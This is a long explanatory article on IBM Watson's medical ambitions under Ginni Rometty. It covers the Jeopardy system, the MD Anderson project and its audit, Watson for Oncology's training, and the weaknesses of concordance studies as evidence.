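# Ginni Rometty's promises for IBM Watson in medicine, and the criticism of them

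## What Watson was and what Rometty promised for medicine

As chief executive of IBM from 2012 to 2020, Ginni Rometty repeatedly told audiences that Watson, the IBM system that had won the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would change medicine. She called the effort the company's "moonshot". IBM built a division around it, spent billions of dollars and signed up some of the best-known cancer hospitals in the United States. Critics say her claims far exceeded what the products could do, the evidence for them and the revenue they earned.

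Rometty studied engineering and computer science at Northwestern University and joined IBM in 1981 as a systems engineer. She rose through the consulting business and then ran sales, marketing and strategy, according to her introduction in *CEO Ginni Rometty Envisions a Bright Future for IBM* (2014), the transcript of a breakfast at the Economic Club of Washington. She also sat on the board of Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer center whose specialists trained IBM's main cancer product.

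### The quiz machine

David Ferrucci, a scientist at IBM's research labs, proposed the Watson project to his bosses in 2006, according to Lohr's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021). Ferrucci (2013) recalled that the *Jeopardy!* match took place on January 14, 2011, in front of IBM executives and major clients, and aired a month later. Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two strongest players in the show's history, and IBM planned to give the $1 million prize to charity. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* was already reporting on IBM's plans to use Watson for medical diagnosis.

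A *Jeopardy!* clue is a statement, and the contestant has to name the person or thing it describes. Wrong answers cost money, so a good player must know when not to answer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how Watson chose an answer and decided whether to give it. One of the paper's examples, the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974," shows most of how the system worked.

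The program first parsed the clue to determine the kind of answer needed. It then searched a store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, with no connection to the web, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. A quick test cut these to about a hundred. The program looked for passages supporting each remaining candidate, and more than fifty separate scoring programs rated those passages. For a clue asking who was pardoned, one passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally on that evidence, but one that compares grammatical structure rates Nixon higher because he received the pardon.

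Watson's last step was to estimate its confidence in each candidate answer, meaning the likelihood that it was correct. The team ran the system over a large set of questions with known answers and trained a statistical model to turn all those scores into one number per candidate. If the top number was high enough, Watson buzzed. By 2010 it was attempting about 70 percent of clues and getting about 85 percent of those right. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) cites an analysis of the televised contest in which Watson had the right answer to 75.4 percent of all the clues, and to 94.1 percent of those where its confidence was high.

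Watson was a room-sized search-and-scoring engine built by hand for one game, Jeopardy!, and was unlike today's chatbots. Noever and McKee found that a general language model in a single 9-gigabyte file now answers 67 percent of the clues from 41 years of the show, and that Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model, gets about 95 percent of a small sample. In 2011 no other system came close to Watson, and people who watched it win understandably wanted to know what else it could do.

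### Why treatment advice is a different task

Every *Jeopardy!* clue has a known correct answer, so the team could train Watson on past clues. Watson's confidence scores were meaningful only because the team could check them against thousands of these answers.

A cancer case doesn't come with a known correct answer. Two good oncologists may choose different drugs for the same patient, and both choices may be defensible. How the patient fares over months or years may show whether a choice was right, but nobody can see how the same patient would have done on the other drug. Engineers can train a system to agree with particular doctors, but agreement doesn't show that the choice was right. The published literature doesn't always have the answer either. *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2015, described the attempt to model the decisions of lung-cancer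 specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering. For some of those decisions, no journal article or guideline yet gave the right answer, and the only way to get it was to watch the doctors work.

Medical records are also harder to process than quiz clues, which are a sentence or two of clean text. A patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, many of them full of errors, in a format that suits hospital administrators better than doctors. Neil Mehta, a physician at the Cleveland Clinic who was working with IBM on software to distill such records, told IEEE Spectrum, "We are not there yet." Doctors' notes pose a further difficulty. In *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that AI systems of the time could not understand ambiguity in medical text and missed subtle clues that a human doctor would notice.

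Lohr reports that early in IBM's partnership with the University of North Carolina, the oncologists, who had seen the quiz show, thought Watson was an answer machine, while IBM's engineers struggled with incomplete, messy genetic data. "We talked past each other for about a year," said Norman Sharpless, who then headed the cancer center.

Adapting the system even from one kind of trivia to another had taken work. In 2008 Ferrucci and colleagues tried it on questions from TREC, a standard research evaluation with simpler wording than *Jeopardy!*. Without changes, it answered about 35 percent correctly. After the team added specialized components and retrained the ranking on TREC questions, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. It was encouraging that the design adapted within weeks, but the retraining again used questions with known answers, which are in short supply in medicine.

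According to Lohr, Ferrucci told colleagues on the business side that Watson identified word patterns and predicted answers for a trivia game. He said it was not an all-purpose answer box ready for the commercial world and might well fail a second-grade reading comprehension test. They listened politely, but "it wasn't the marketing message," he recalled. He left IBM the following year. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told Lohr that he had recommended narrow demonstrations, such as predicting who would react badly to a particular drug, instead of cancer treatment, and was told he didn't understand.

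Both men were speaking a decade later, when the outcome was known, so some allowance for hindsight is fair. But the 2010 paper had already cautioned that the quiz did not cover every aspect of question answering. Ferrucci's warning was about selling Watson before anyone had adapted it to medicine, not about medical uses themselves. The 2010 paper listed health care among the fields the technology might serve, and in *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) set out a vision of a system to support doctors' decisions, along with the steps needed to adapt the technology to the field.

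### What Rometty said, 2013 to 2017

IBM began marketing Watson before Rometty took over. The day after Watson won *Jeopardy!*, the company ran an advertisement saying it was already "exploring ways to apply Watson skills" to health care, finance, law and academia.

Rometty's own early statements expressed large hopes for Watson but set a clear limit on its role. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation with Ginni Rometty* (2013), she counted the cancer work among the "grand challenges" that drew people to IBM. On whether the machine would replace everyone, she said "Not at all" and added, "If anything, it's giving you advice." That May, in an interview at a conference of venture capitalists, she said that Watson learns and that since the quiz show "we put it to work for medicine", naming Memorial Sloan Kettering, MD Anderson and Columbia as partners (Hempel 2013, *Ginni Rometty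 reveals the future of Watson*).

Rometty had become much bolder by the Economic Club breakfast of December 3, 2014. She recalled thinking, after she met the first medical client, "We are going to transform health care with this." She said that the system Sloan Kettering's doctors had trained "understands and can read medical records", and that IBM had fed it every medical journal, hundreds of textbooks and 12 million pages of evidence. She put its reach at one million patients in Southeast Asia. She first said IBM had "just rolled out" the system to a hospital group there, but about a minute later said it was "about to roll out". She again said that Watson would augment people's decisions and was "not about replacement".

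On April 13, 2015, IBM launched Watson Health, a separate division to sell health data, analytics and AI products. In its announcement, IBM (2015) named Apple, Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic as partners, promised a staff of at least 2,000 and disclosed the purchase of two health data companies, Explorys and Phytel. John Kelly, a senior vice president, told Clancy (2015), in *IBM's new health care prescription*, that the division's platform would become "the largest site of health care data in the world" in the not so distant future.

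Rometty's best-known statement followed within days, on Charlie Rose's television interview program. *IBM CEO* (Slabodkin, 2015) reports that she recalled IBM's part in the moon landing, then said, "our moonshot will be the impact we will have on health care." She said it had already started and that she was "absolutely positive about it". Business Insider's *This is CEO Ginni Rometty's biggest hope for IBM* also has her account of what Watson did for a woman with breast cancer. She said it looked at all the woman's medical records and returned probable diagnoses, the reasons for them and a "percent confidence". On the quiz show, that percentage had been the chance that Watson's answer matched the card, but Rometty did not say what it meant for a diagnosis. In October she used the phrase "Our moon shot" again, to Fortune (2015).

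At the World Health Care Congress in Washington in 2016, Rometty said that "Cognitive computing is the future of healthcare", using IBM's marketing term for systems that learn from data and text. By then she was calling health care "one of our moonshots". According to Healthcare Innovation's report of the speech, *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2016), she said Watson would change the discovery of treatments, the delivery of care and wellness. "Today, Watson does 30 things," she said, and IBM was teaching it to read X-rays. She said that Watson for Oncology, the product that came out of the Sloan Kettering work, analyzed a patient's records and ranked the treatment options, with supporting evidence. Its sources now included 14,000 hours of curated data from the hospital and 300 medical publications, fewer than the "every journal" of 2014.

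Rometty's promises reached their high point on February 20, 2017, when she opened the annual conference of HIMSS, the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society, in Orlando before more than 7,000 people. Digital Health's *IBM's CEO says AI will unlock golden era for health* (2017) reported that she hoped to persuade them that cognitive health care was "real and here and can change almost everything about healthcare". MedCity News (2017) worded the quotation slightly differently, as "mainstream, it's real and it's here", and also quoted her as saying that "moonshots are made to be landed."

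HealthTech's *IBM CEO Touts Watson as Taking the Lead* (2017) reported Rometty's claim that Watson, across all industries, was on a path to "touch" one billion consumers by the end of that year. She also said that in a test on 1,000 cancer cases at North Carolina, Watson and the doctors had agreed nearly every time, and that in 30 percent of the cases Watson had found additional items a doctor could act on. That test used genetic data, and the software matched a patient's mutations against research papers. This task was much closer to Watson's old strength in searching text than ranking treatments was.

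Rometty also qualified her promises in the speech. Healthcare Innovation's *Cognitive Computing Has Put Us on the Verge of a "Golden Age"* (2017) quotes her on her thinking when she became chief executive: "I would never be arrogant enough to believe we could change healthcare itself", only "some small piece of it". But a few sentences later she said "we can change large pieces of healthcare". She said the golden age would arrive only if people shaped the technology wisely, and that Watson would support doctors and nouns nurses, not replace them, a point she had by then been making for four years. I think she was sincere and consistent on that last point, but it only settles who makes the decision, and a doctor with the final say still needs good advice.

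### Three kinds of claim

Some of these statements are predictions that can be checked because they include a number or a date. They include the prediction about a billion consumers, although "touch" is a vague verb, and the $10 billion in yearly revenue that Rometty wanted from Watson. Other IBM executives made such predictions too. In September 2017, they said that Watson for Oncology would offer guidance by the end of the year on 12 cancers that make up 80 percent of the world's cases, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

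Other claims describe what a product already did. These matter most to a hospital deciding whether to buy, because a claim like "can read medical records" is either true or false at the time of the decision. IBM's sales staff also made such claims. The medical news outlet STAT quoted one representative as saying that Watson for Oncology could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care.

The rest are aspirations that no result could refute. Rometty set no date for her moonshot and never said what would count as achieving it, whereas President Kennedy's had a deadline and a landing that anyone could see on television. The mission to eradicate cancer, which the press release for the MD Anderson project tied to Watson, is equally untestable.

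| Date | Speaker | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2011 | IBM advertisement | "Exploring ways to apply Watson skills" to health care | Aspiration |
| May 2013 | Rometty | IBM has put Watson "to work for medicine" | What it already did |
| Dec 2014 | Rometty | The system "understands and can read medical records" | What it already did |
| Dec 2014 | Rometty | One million patients in Southeast Asia will get care based on it | Prediction (number, no date) |
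| Apr 2015 | John Kelly, IBM | Watson Health's platform will be the world's largest site of health data | Prediction (a ranking, no date) |
| Apr 2015 | Rometty | "Our moonshot will be the impact we will have on health care" | Aspiration |
| 2016 | Rometty | Cognitive computing is "the future of healthcare" | Aspiration |
| Feb 2017 | Rometty | Cognitive health care is "real and here" | What it already did |
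| Feb 2017 | Rometty | Watson found more to act on in 30 percent of 1,000 cancer cases | What it already did |
| Feb 2017 | Rometty | One billion consumers by the end of 2017 | Prediction (number and date) |
| Sept 2017 | Other IBM executives | Guidance on 12 cancers by the end of the year | Prediction (number and date) |
| 2017 | IBM sales representative | Watson for Oncology can identify "even new approaches" | What it already did |

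Checking a claim about Watson requires knowing which Watson product it refers to. Eric Brown, Watson's research director, told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that Watson was a "collection of cognitive-computing technologies", not a single program, and that IBM combined them differently for each customer. By 2017 the brand also covered products that drew on the health data companies IBM had bought. Rometty told the HIMSS audience that IBM analyzed 44 percent of all cases in Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes. That figure may well have been accurate, but it was not evidence that the software could read a patient's chart.

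## The MD Anderson project, 2012 to 2017

In May 2013 Rometty said that IBM had put Watson "to work for medicine" and named three partners, including the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital had signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. Over four years it paid IBM and the consultancy PwC about $62 million for the Oncology Expert Advisor, but never put it into clinical use. The people involved have given very different reasons for this.

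### What the system was for

MD Anderson treats more than 100,000 patients a year in Houston, and its specialists know things that a doctor in a small community practice may not. The Oncology Expert Advisor was supposed to pass that knowledge on. The project's paper, *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, describes it as a simulated consultation between colleagues. The software would summarize a patient's history from the medical record, suggest treatments with the evidence for them, advise on managing the patient's care, and match the patient to clinical trials. Lynda Chin, the genomic scientist who conceived and led the project, stressed trial matching because, she said, "what we know today will not be enough for many patients."

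The project first targeted a single disease, myelodysplastic syndrome, which affects the bone marrow and can turn into leukemia. According to the trade magazine CIO, the hospital and IBM added five types of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years after that, and they extended the contract 12 times. Rob Merkel, who ran IBM's oncology business, told the Wall Street Journal that the focus changed because the project was in an "evaluation phase", according to *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* in Becker's Hospital Review. That's a fair description of research, but each new cancer also required new training and testing before any version was finished.

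### The press release and the ditch

On October 18, 2013, MD Anderson (2013) and IBM announced that the hospital "is using" Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer". The rest of the release was more careful in places. The hospital and IBM promised to show a prototype and wrote that the system "is expected to" do several things for doctors, but they described other functions, such as suggesting treatments, as if it could already perform them. The hospital had launched its Moon Shots program in fall 2012, well before Rometty adopted the metaphor for IBM.

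According to a paper put before the University of Texas System Board of Regents (2014) the following February, the leukemia version had gone into "live system testing and clinical evaluation" on October 1, less than three weeks before the announcement. In November, MD Anderson's page for patients, *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013), still said that the system "will soon be used" by doctors. So "is using" meant that the hospital was testing a prototype, and Rometty made her remark in May, about five months before that testing began.

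In the October 2013 press release, Manoj Saxena, the executive in charge of Watson, said that data "no longer needs to be a challenge". But in a transcript from the same month, he said that the MD Anderson project had been "in a ditch" in early 2013, according to a January 2014 Wall Street Journal story relayed by IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* (2014).

The two statements can both be true. The project could have been stuck in the winter and recovered by the fall, and the regents' paper described the first test results as positive. But the release mentioned only a "year-long collaboration", without indicating that it had gone badly for part of the year. The project also grew from one blood disease to six when the regents approved the leukemia contract on February 13, 2013, eight months after the first agreement. MD Anderson and IBM were therefore expanding the project at about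 the time when, by Saxena's account, it was stuck.

In June 2015 Koichi Takahashi, a leukemia specialist at MD Anderson, told the Washington Post that Watson's ability to put together a patient's history was "amazing" and added, "He beats me." A photo caption in Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) had already described another leukemia specialist as using Watson "while consulting with patients and colleagues". The system was then in an internal pilot, though anyone who saw the caption would reasonably have thought it was in ordinary use.

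### The outside pilots that never happened

According to the regents' paper, the tool had been proven feasible by February 2014, but it was not yet known whether physicians outside a specialty cancer center would be willing to use it. The plan was to hire an outside firm, for up to $15 million in donated money, to install and test the system at other providers in MD Anderson's network, such as Banner Health in Phoenix. If that went well, the hospital would add more cancers and partners, and eventually extend the system to its whole network.

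PwC got the work, and its contract included pilots at other hospitals, but none took place. Chin told the auditors that the partner hospitals had shown "a lack of engagement or interest" and that compliance and information security reviews for the cloud database took too long.

In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a critique of the project, Dinsmore argues that these reasons conflict, because a hospital with no interest never gets as far as a security review. He also points out that the team had 30 months, and he suspects, without offering evidence, that the partners refused to upload confidential patient records to IBM's cloud. The two reasons can both be true, though, since one hospital may lose interest while another waits for its security staff, or a hospital may lose interest because it has waited so long. Still, the regents had been told that the willingness of outside doctors was the open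 question, and two and a half years later the project's only answer was Chin's report that the partners weren't interested.

In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its old medical records software, ClinicStation, with software from Epic. Both internal pilots, for leukemia and for lung cancer, had run on ClinicStation, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor to the new software. The Advisor's information on drugs and trials also went out of date. Voicebot's *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* suggests that the software change may be the most important fact in the affair. The change helps explain why the work stopped when it did, but it can't explain the missing outside pilots, which the regents had taken up two years earlier.

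IBM ended its support for the pilot and demonstration systems on September 1, 2016. The agreement in force at the time said that the system "is not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited treating patients with it, except as needed for testing.

### The audit

The University of Texas System's auditors examined the project that fall, and the university made their report public on January 31, 2017. The report attracted little notice until February 17, when The Cancer Letter published *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures*. Forbes followed on February 19. Rometty gave her HIMSS keynote the next day and did not name MD Anderson.

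The auditors counted $62.1 million in payments to outside firms by the end of August 2016, about $39 million of it to IBM and nearly $23 million to PwC. That leaves out the work of the hospital's own staff. Their findings about how the hospital spent the money were harsh:

- **Bidding.** Only one of the seven service agreements, worth $18.75 million, went through a competitive process. As Dworetzky (2017), in *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold*, reports, two of the others, worth about $41.7 million together, lacked even the formal justification that the rules require for skipping one.
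- **Board approval.** The hospital "consistently set" fees "just below the amount that would have required Board approval", according to the report as quoted by Fierce Biotech.
- **IT review.** The project did not go through the hospital's normal approval process for information technology.
- **Invoices.** The hospital paid them in full whether or not the contractors had delivered what they had agreed to.
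- **Donations.** The hospital spent gifts that had not yet arrived, which left the project with a deficit of $11.59 million, as Ars Technica reports.

Chin disputed much of this. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she admitted that signing one change order without authority was "genuinely a mistake", but said people quickly noticed and fixed it. She also said that the project was an experiment, not an IT system, and that the hospital's chief information officer, his deputy and the chief technology officer had all been involved in its weekly meetings. If they objected to how she ran it, they could have told her there. That answers the charge that she kept the IT department uninformed, but not the auditors' point that the department should have been overseeing the work. Such oversight is meant to catch problems like the failure to connect the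 system to Epic.

Chin said of the invoices that the contractors, IBM and PwC, had met their deliverables, although these "weren't exactly identical" to what the contract had specified 18 months earlier. William McRaven, the university system's chancellor, partly agreed with her. He accepted that goals shift in research and often make the original contract terms moot, but said the records were too incomplete to tell whether the contractors had met the revised milestones.

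Ronald DePinho, the hospital's president and Chin's husband, defended the project to his staff and then resigned in March. CIO attributes his resignation to the fallout from the project, though he had faced other controversies since 2011.

### Three explanations

Dinsmore blames poor leadership. He writes that Chin was an accomplished medical researcher, but that her résumé showed no experience in artificial intelligence or in managing IT projects, and that the project badly needed a manager with the power to say no. He also faults the team for not finding out whether anyone wanted the product. He thinks MD Anderson started with Watson and then looked for a use for it. As evidence, he points to the first disease chosen, myelodysplastic syndrome, of which the hospital treated only about 300 cases a year. The contract shows that the partners had commercial hopes from the start. If the system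 went into full operation, MD Anderson was to pay IBM about a third of the value it got from Watson, with a minimum of $450,000 a month.

Chin put more weight on the difficulty of the task when she spoke to STAT later in 2017, for an investigation that Scientific American republished. Her team spent countless hours on the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in patients' records, and she said that getting a machine to read a record was "a lot harder than anyone thought." She described the shortage of patients to learn from as the bigger obstacle. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer are too few for a researcher looking for the small groups that respond differently to a drug, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more patients.

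Dinsmore doesn't believe that messy records caused the project to fail. He argues that if the problem had been insurmountable, the team would have known by the time it asked to add five more leukemias. He dates that request to 18 months into the project, but the regents' approval date and the audit's chronology indicate that it came at eight months. He also assumes that the team judged its own difficulties well, which is hard to reconcile with his view that it was incompetently led.

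The project's paper has better evidence on this point. The researchers tested the software on the past records of about 1,000 patients for whom they had established the correct answers. They measured how well it extracted facts using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the software's findings that are correct) with recall (the share of the facts it should have found that it did find):

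F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The software scored 90 to 96 percent on facts that don't depend on time, such as the diagnosis, but only 63 to 65 percent on facts that do, such as which treatments a patient had received and when. This was a serious weakness, because an oncologist choosing the next drug has to know which ones the patient has already had. It also gives some reason to doubt Rometty's statement in 2014 that the system trained at Sloan Kettering "understands and can read medical records". That was a separate product, but IBM's engineers worked beside the MD Anderson team too, and the software still got the treatment history wrong much of the time.

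The software did better at the next step, suggesting treatments. It suggested 99.9 percent of the treatments it should have, with 88 percent precision, meaning about one suggestion in eight was wrong by the researchers' reference answers. Both figures were around 97 percent when it screened patients for trials. These are good results for a prototype and support the paper's modest conclusion that the idea was technically feasible, but they don't show that any patient would have been better off.

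Chin's point about too little data is a weaker explanation of the failure. A shortage of patients would have kept Watson from discovering things that MD Anderson's specialists didn't know. But the original purpose was to give other doctors what those specialists already knew, which didn't require a national network of records. Dinsmore adds, reasonably, that the team knew from the start how many patients it had.

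IBM denied that the project had failed technically. A spokesperson told Forbes that it "was a success, and likely could have been deployed" if the hospital had chosen to go on. As evidence, IBM said that Watson had achieved 90 percent accuracy in lung cancer, "as reported in the state's finding". Chin also told Xconomy that the project was "a success technically."

The audit contains no such finding by the state. The auditors wrote that the hospital's oncology staff had told them of an accuracy "near 90 percent" in an internal pilot, and had also said the system needed "significant updating" before further tests. Becker's describes the figure as agreement with experts, which is a weaker standard than correctness. The figure also covers only lung cancer, while the project had spent its first years on leukemia. IBM's claim that the hospital could probably have deployed the system is hard to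 reconcile with the agreement's statement that the system wasn't ready for clinical use.

IBM was more justified in saying that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology", as one of its executives told BioWorld. The auditors had looked at contracts, purchasing and compliance. They warned that their results were not an opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. Critics who cite the audit as proof that Watson couldn't advise on cancer are therefore misusing it. For the same reason, IBM cannot dismiss the audit as irrelevant to the technology and also quote it for the 90 percent figure.

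Bad management is enough to explain the unbid contracts, the deficit and the neglected link to Epic, but not the errors in the treatment timelines, which came from the difficulty of the task. The project establishes fairly little about Watson beyond the fact that, after four years with one of the best cancer hospitals in the country, IBM had a promising prototype that still needed a lot of work. In early 2017 MD Anderson invited bids from companies to take over the project, and said that earlier contractors could apply. IBM declined to tell the Wall Street Journal whether it had applied.

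## How Watson for Oncology gave advice, and what doctors and reporters found

While the MD Anderson project was winding down, IBM was selling hospitals a different cancer product, Watson for Oncology, which specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had been training since 2012. STAT's reporters investigated how it worked in a September 2017 article that Scientific American republished. They interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts, visited a Florida hospital that used the product, and sat in on a training session in New York.

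### One patient's case

Rometty claimed in 2014 that the system could read records. Three years later, a nurse named Jean Thompson at the Florida hospital, Jupiter Medical Center, read them herself and spent about 90 minutes a week typing patients' details into the system. Hospitals could also link it to their electronic records. IBM said the software could extract and summarize much of a record's text, though a clinician had to verify the result.

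After Thompson entered a case, she clicked a button marked "Ask Watson" and got a list of treatments in three colors. Green meant recommended, orange meant worth considering and red meant not recommended. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. It also supplied journal articles. Sujal Shah, one of the oncologists, said that they made him more confident in the regimen but that he learned nothing new from them.

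Watson ranked treatments based on what Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had taught it. A separate search then found articles to support the ranking, but these played no part in producing it and did not always match the recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only for patients whose cancer had reached them, and the study Watson cited covered only such patients. He had no way to find out why Watson had recommended the drug.

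### How the doctors trained it

In August 2018, Daniela Hernandez and Ted Greenwald described Watson's training in the Wall Street Journal (reproduced in Low, 2018, *For IBM, the Right Watson Strategy Is Far From Elementary*). The hospital's specialists and IBM's engineers ranked the features of a patient's history that mattered, such as the tumor's location, and the studies of each therapy. Then they ran test cases and adjusted the output until it agreed with the doctors' judgment.

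At the session STAT attended, on bladder cancer, five engineers and three oncologists had to decide what Watson should recommend for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The other option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The group had to choose the colors even though Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said, "There's a lack of evidence, and you don't know if something should be in ..."

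A system that learned from outcomes would instead use the records of many patients, including their treatments and how long they lived, to look for the treatments after which similar patients did best. That's hard to do well, because doctors treat sicker patients differently, but such a system could in principle find something its trainers didn't know. Watson for Oncology couldn't, because if its trainers preferred one drug for a certain kind of patient, it showed that drug in green even if patients on another drug lived longer.

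Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He said the hospital followed good trials where they existed, and that its doctors' vast experience was the next best thing where they didn't. That's a respectable view, but IBM and some of its customers described the product differently. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, told STAT that "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed the database held information on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best.

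An oncologist writing for Science-Based Medicine laughed out loud at DiSanzo's remark, because it's well known among cancer doctors that there is an "MSKCC way" of doing things that other centers don't always follow.

### Complaints from abroad

By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the product, but only two of the hospitals that had adopted it were in the United States. Much of the criticism came from abroad. Leif Jensen, who directs the center that includes the oncology department at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, said Watson put too much stress on American studies. His hospital dropped the project after its doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33 percent of cases. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. A hospital official in Taiwan, which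 follows American guidelines, found the advice useful but said his patients often needed lower doses.

IBM answered that hospitals could customize the system and that the company had convened an international group of advisers. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand added the Japanese guidelines that its doctors followed for stomach cancer. Nan Chen, who ran the program there, said the doctors then saw little point in getting back from Watson the advice they had just put into it. Because Watson ranks treatments by expert opinion, it may recommend drugs that a hospital can't use if the experts are in New York, but if they are local, it gives the hospital's specialists little that they don't already know.

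Keeping the system current was also hard. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week, after one conference presentation. The team couldn't update Watson that quickly because it had to add new literature and new cases.

STAT found no independent study of whether the product worked. Andrew Norden, an oncologist who had just left his post as Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, told the reporters that IBM hadn't needed a clinical trial before selling it, and pointed out that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes. But jumping from a plane without a parachute is almost always fatal, while a patient at Jupiter whose doctors didn't consult Watson would usually have received the same treatment anyway.

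### Norden's slides

Norden had been far more critical inside the company than in public. On June 1, 2017, IBM (2017) quoted him in a press release as saying that new studies showed Watson's technologies "are doing what we expect them to do". But on June 26 and July 27 he presented slides that IBM shared widely among Watson Health's managers. A year later STAT obtained parts of them and published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

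Norden wrote that the system's recommendations were "often inaccurate" and blamed the training. One or two doctors had trained it for each type of cancer, using synthetic cases, which were patients the doctors had invented. For the eight cancers he listed, the number of training cases ranged from 106 (ovarian) to 635 (lung), and IBM had chosen these numbers "without statistical input". He also wrote that some of the advice differed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which American oncologists commonly consult. A doctor at Jupiter had told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases", and said the hospital had bought the product partly for marketing.

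The best-known example in the slides is a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns of severe or fatal hemorrhage and says not to give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. DiSanzo said the same in a blog post that August, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing*. The documents STAT saw did not mention harm to any patient.

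The bevacizumab case is weaker evidence of danger to patients than many retellings suggest, because testing is supposed to find such errors. But IBM's reply covers only that case. According to the slides, both customers and IBM's own specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

A Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients gives some outside support to Norden's point about guidelines. Doctors' treatment differed from Watson's advice 44 percent of the time, and in a third of those cases, the doctors said this was because the advice didn't match the American guidelines. The figures appear in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review of AI tools for cancer teams by Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026).

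### What agreement with doctors can prove

IBM's main evidence for the product was concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched the doctors' choice. According to BioWorld, IBM wanted patients far from an elite cancer center to get comparable care, and agreement with good doctors suggested that they would. Some of the highest figures came from Manipal Hospitals in India, where concordance was 93 percent for breast cancer and 96.4 percent for lung cancer, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*.

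Norden wrote that IBM had designed the concordance studies "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". The published studies suggest one way this could happen. Most of them count a match if the doctors' choice is anywhere in green or orange, and Watson may list several treatments in those colors. These results, all from Wu and colleagues' review, show how much depends on the orange options:

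| Country and cancer | Patients | Match in green | Match in green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| South Korea, stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| South Korea, colon | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| China, lung | 310 | 34.5% | 85.2% |
| China, colon and rectum | 250 | 80.8% | 91% |

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of these had full data, on 1,738 patients. Watson marked the doctors' choice green in 55 percent of cases, orange in 29 percent and red in almost 10 percent, and didn't offer it in the remaining 6 percent. The paper's main figure for green and orange combined, from a slightly different set of studies, is 81.5 percent, although its breakdown by cancer stage adds up to 84 percent.

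Agreement between Watson and doctors also varied widely from place to place. Wu and colleagues give a range of 23.2 to 95.8 percent across 26 studies, but their table includes a lower figure, 11.9 percent, for 42 stomach cancer patients in China. The 95.8 percent comes from the same Chinese study and is based on 24 women with ovarian cancer. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, found 87.7 percent agreement for stomach cancer at one South Korean hospital.

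Even a high concordance rate is weak evidence that Watson's advice is right, because Watson could still be clearly better or clearly worse than the doctors. Suppose that each of 100 cases has one best treatment, that the doctors choose it in 80, and that Watson's choice matches theirs in 90. If all 10 disagreements are in cases where the doctors were right, Watson is right in only 70 cases. If they are all in cases where the doctors were wrong, and Watson chooses the best treatment each time, it is right in 90.

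Low concordance can be more informative. If Watson agrees with those same doctors in only 33 cases, it can be right in at most 53, counting the 33 where they agree and the 20 the doctors got wrong. But this assumes that each case has one best treatment. In oncology, Watson's choice and the doctors' choice may both be defensible, so the Danish figure shows that doctors in Copenhagen had little use for Watson's advice but doesn't prove that the advice was bad.

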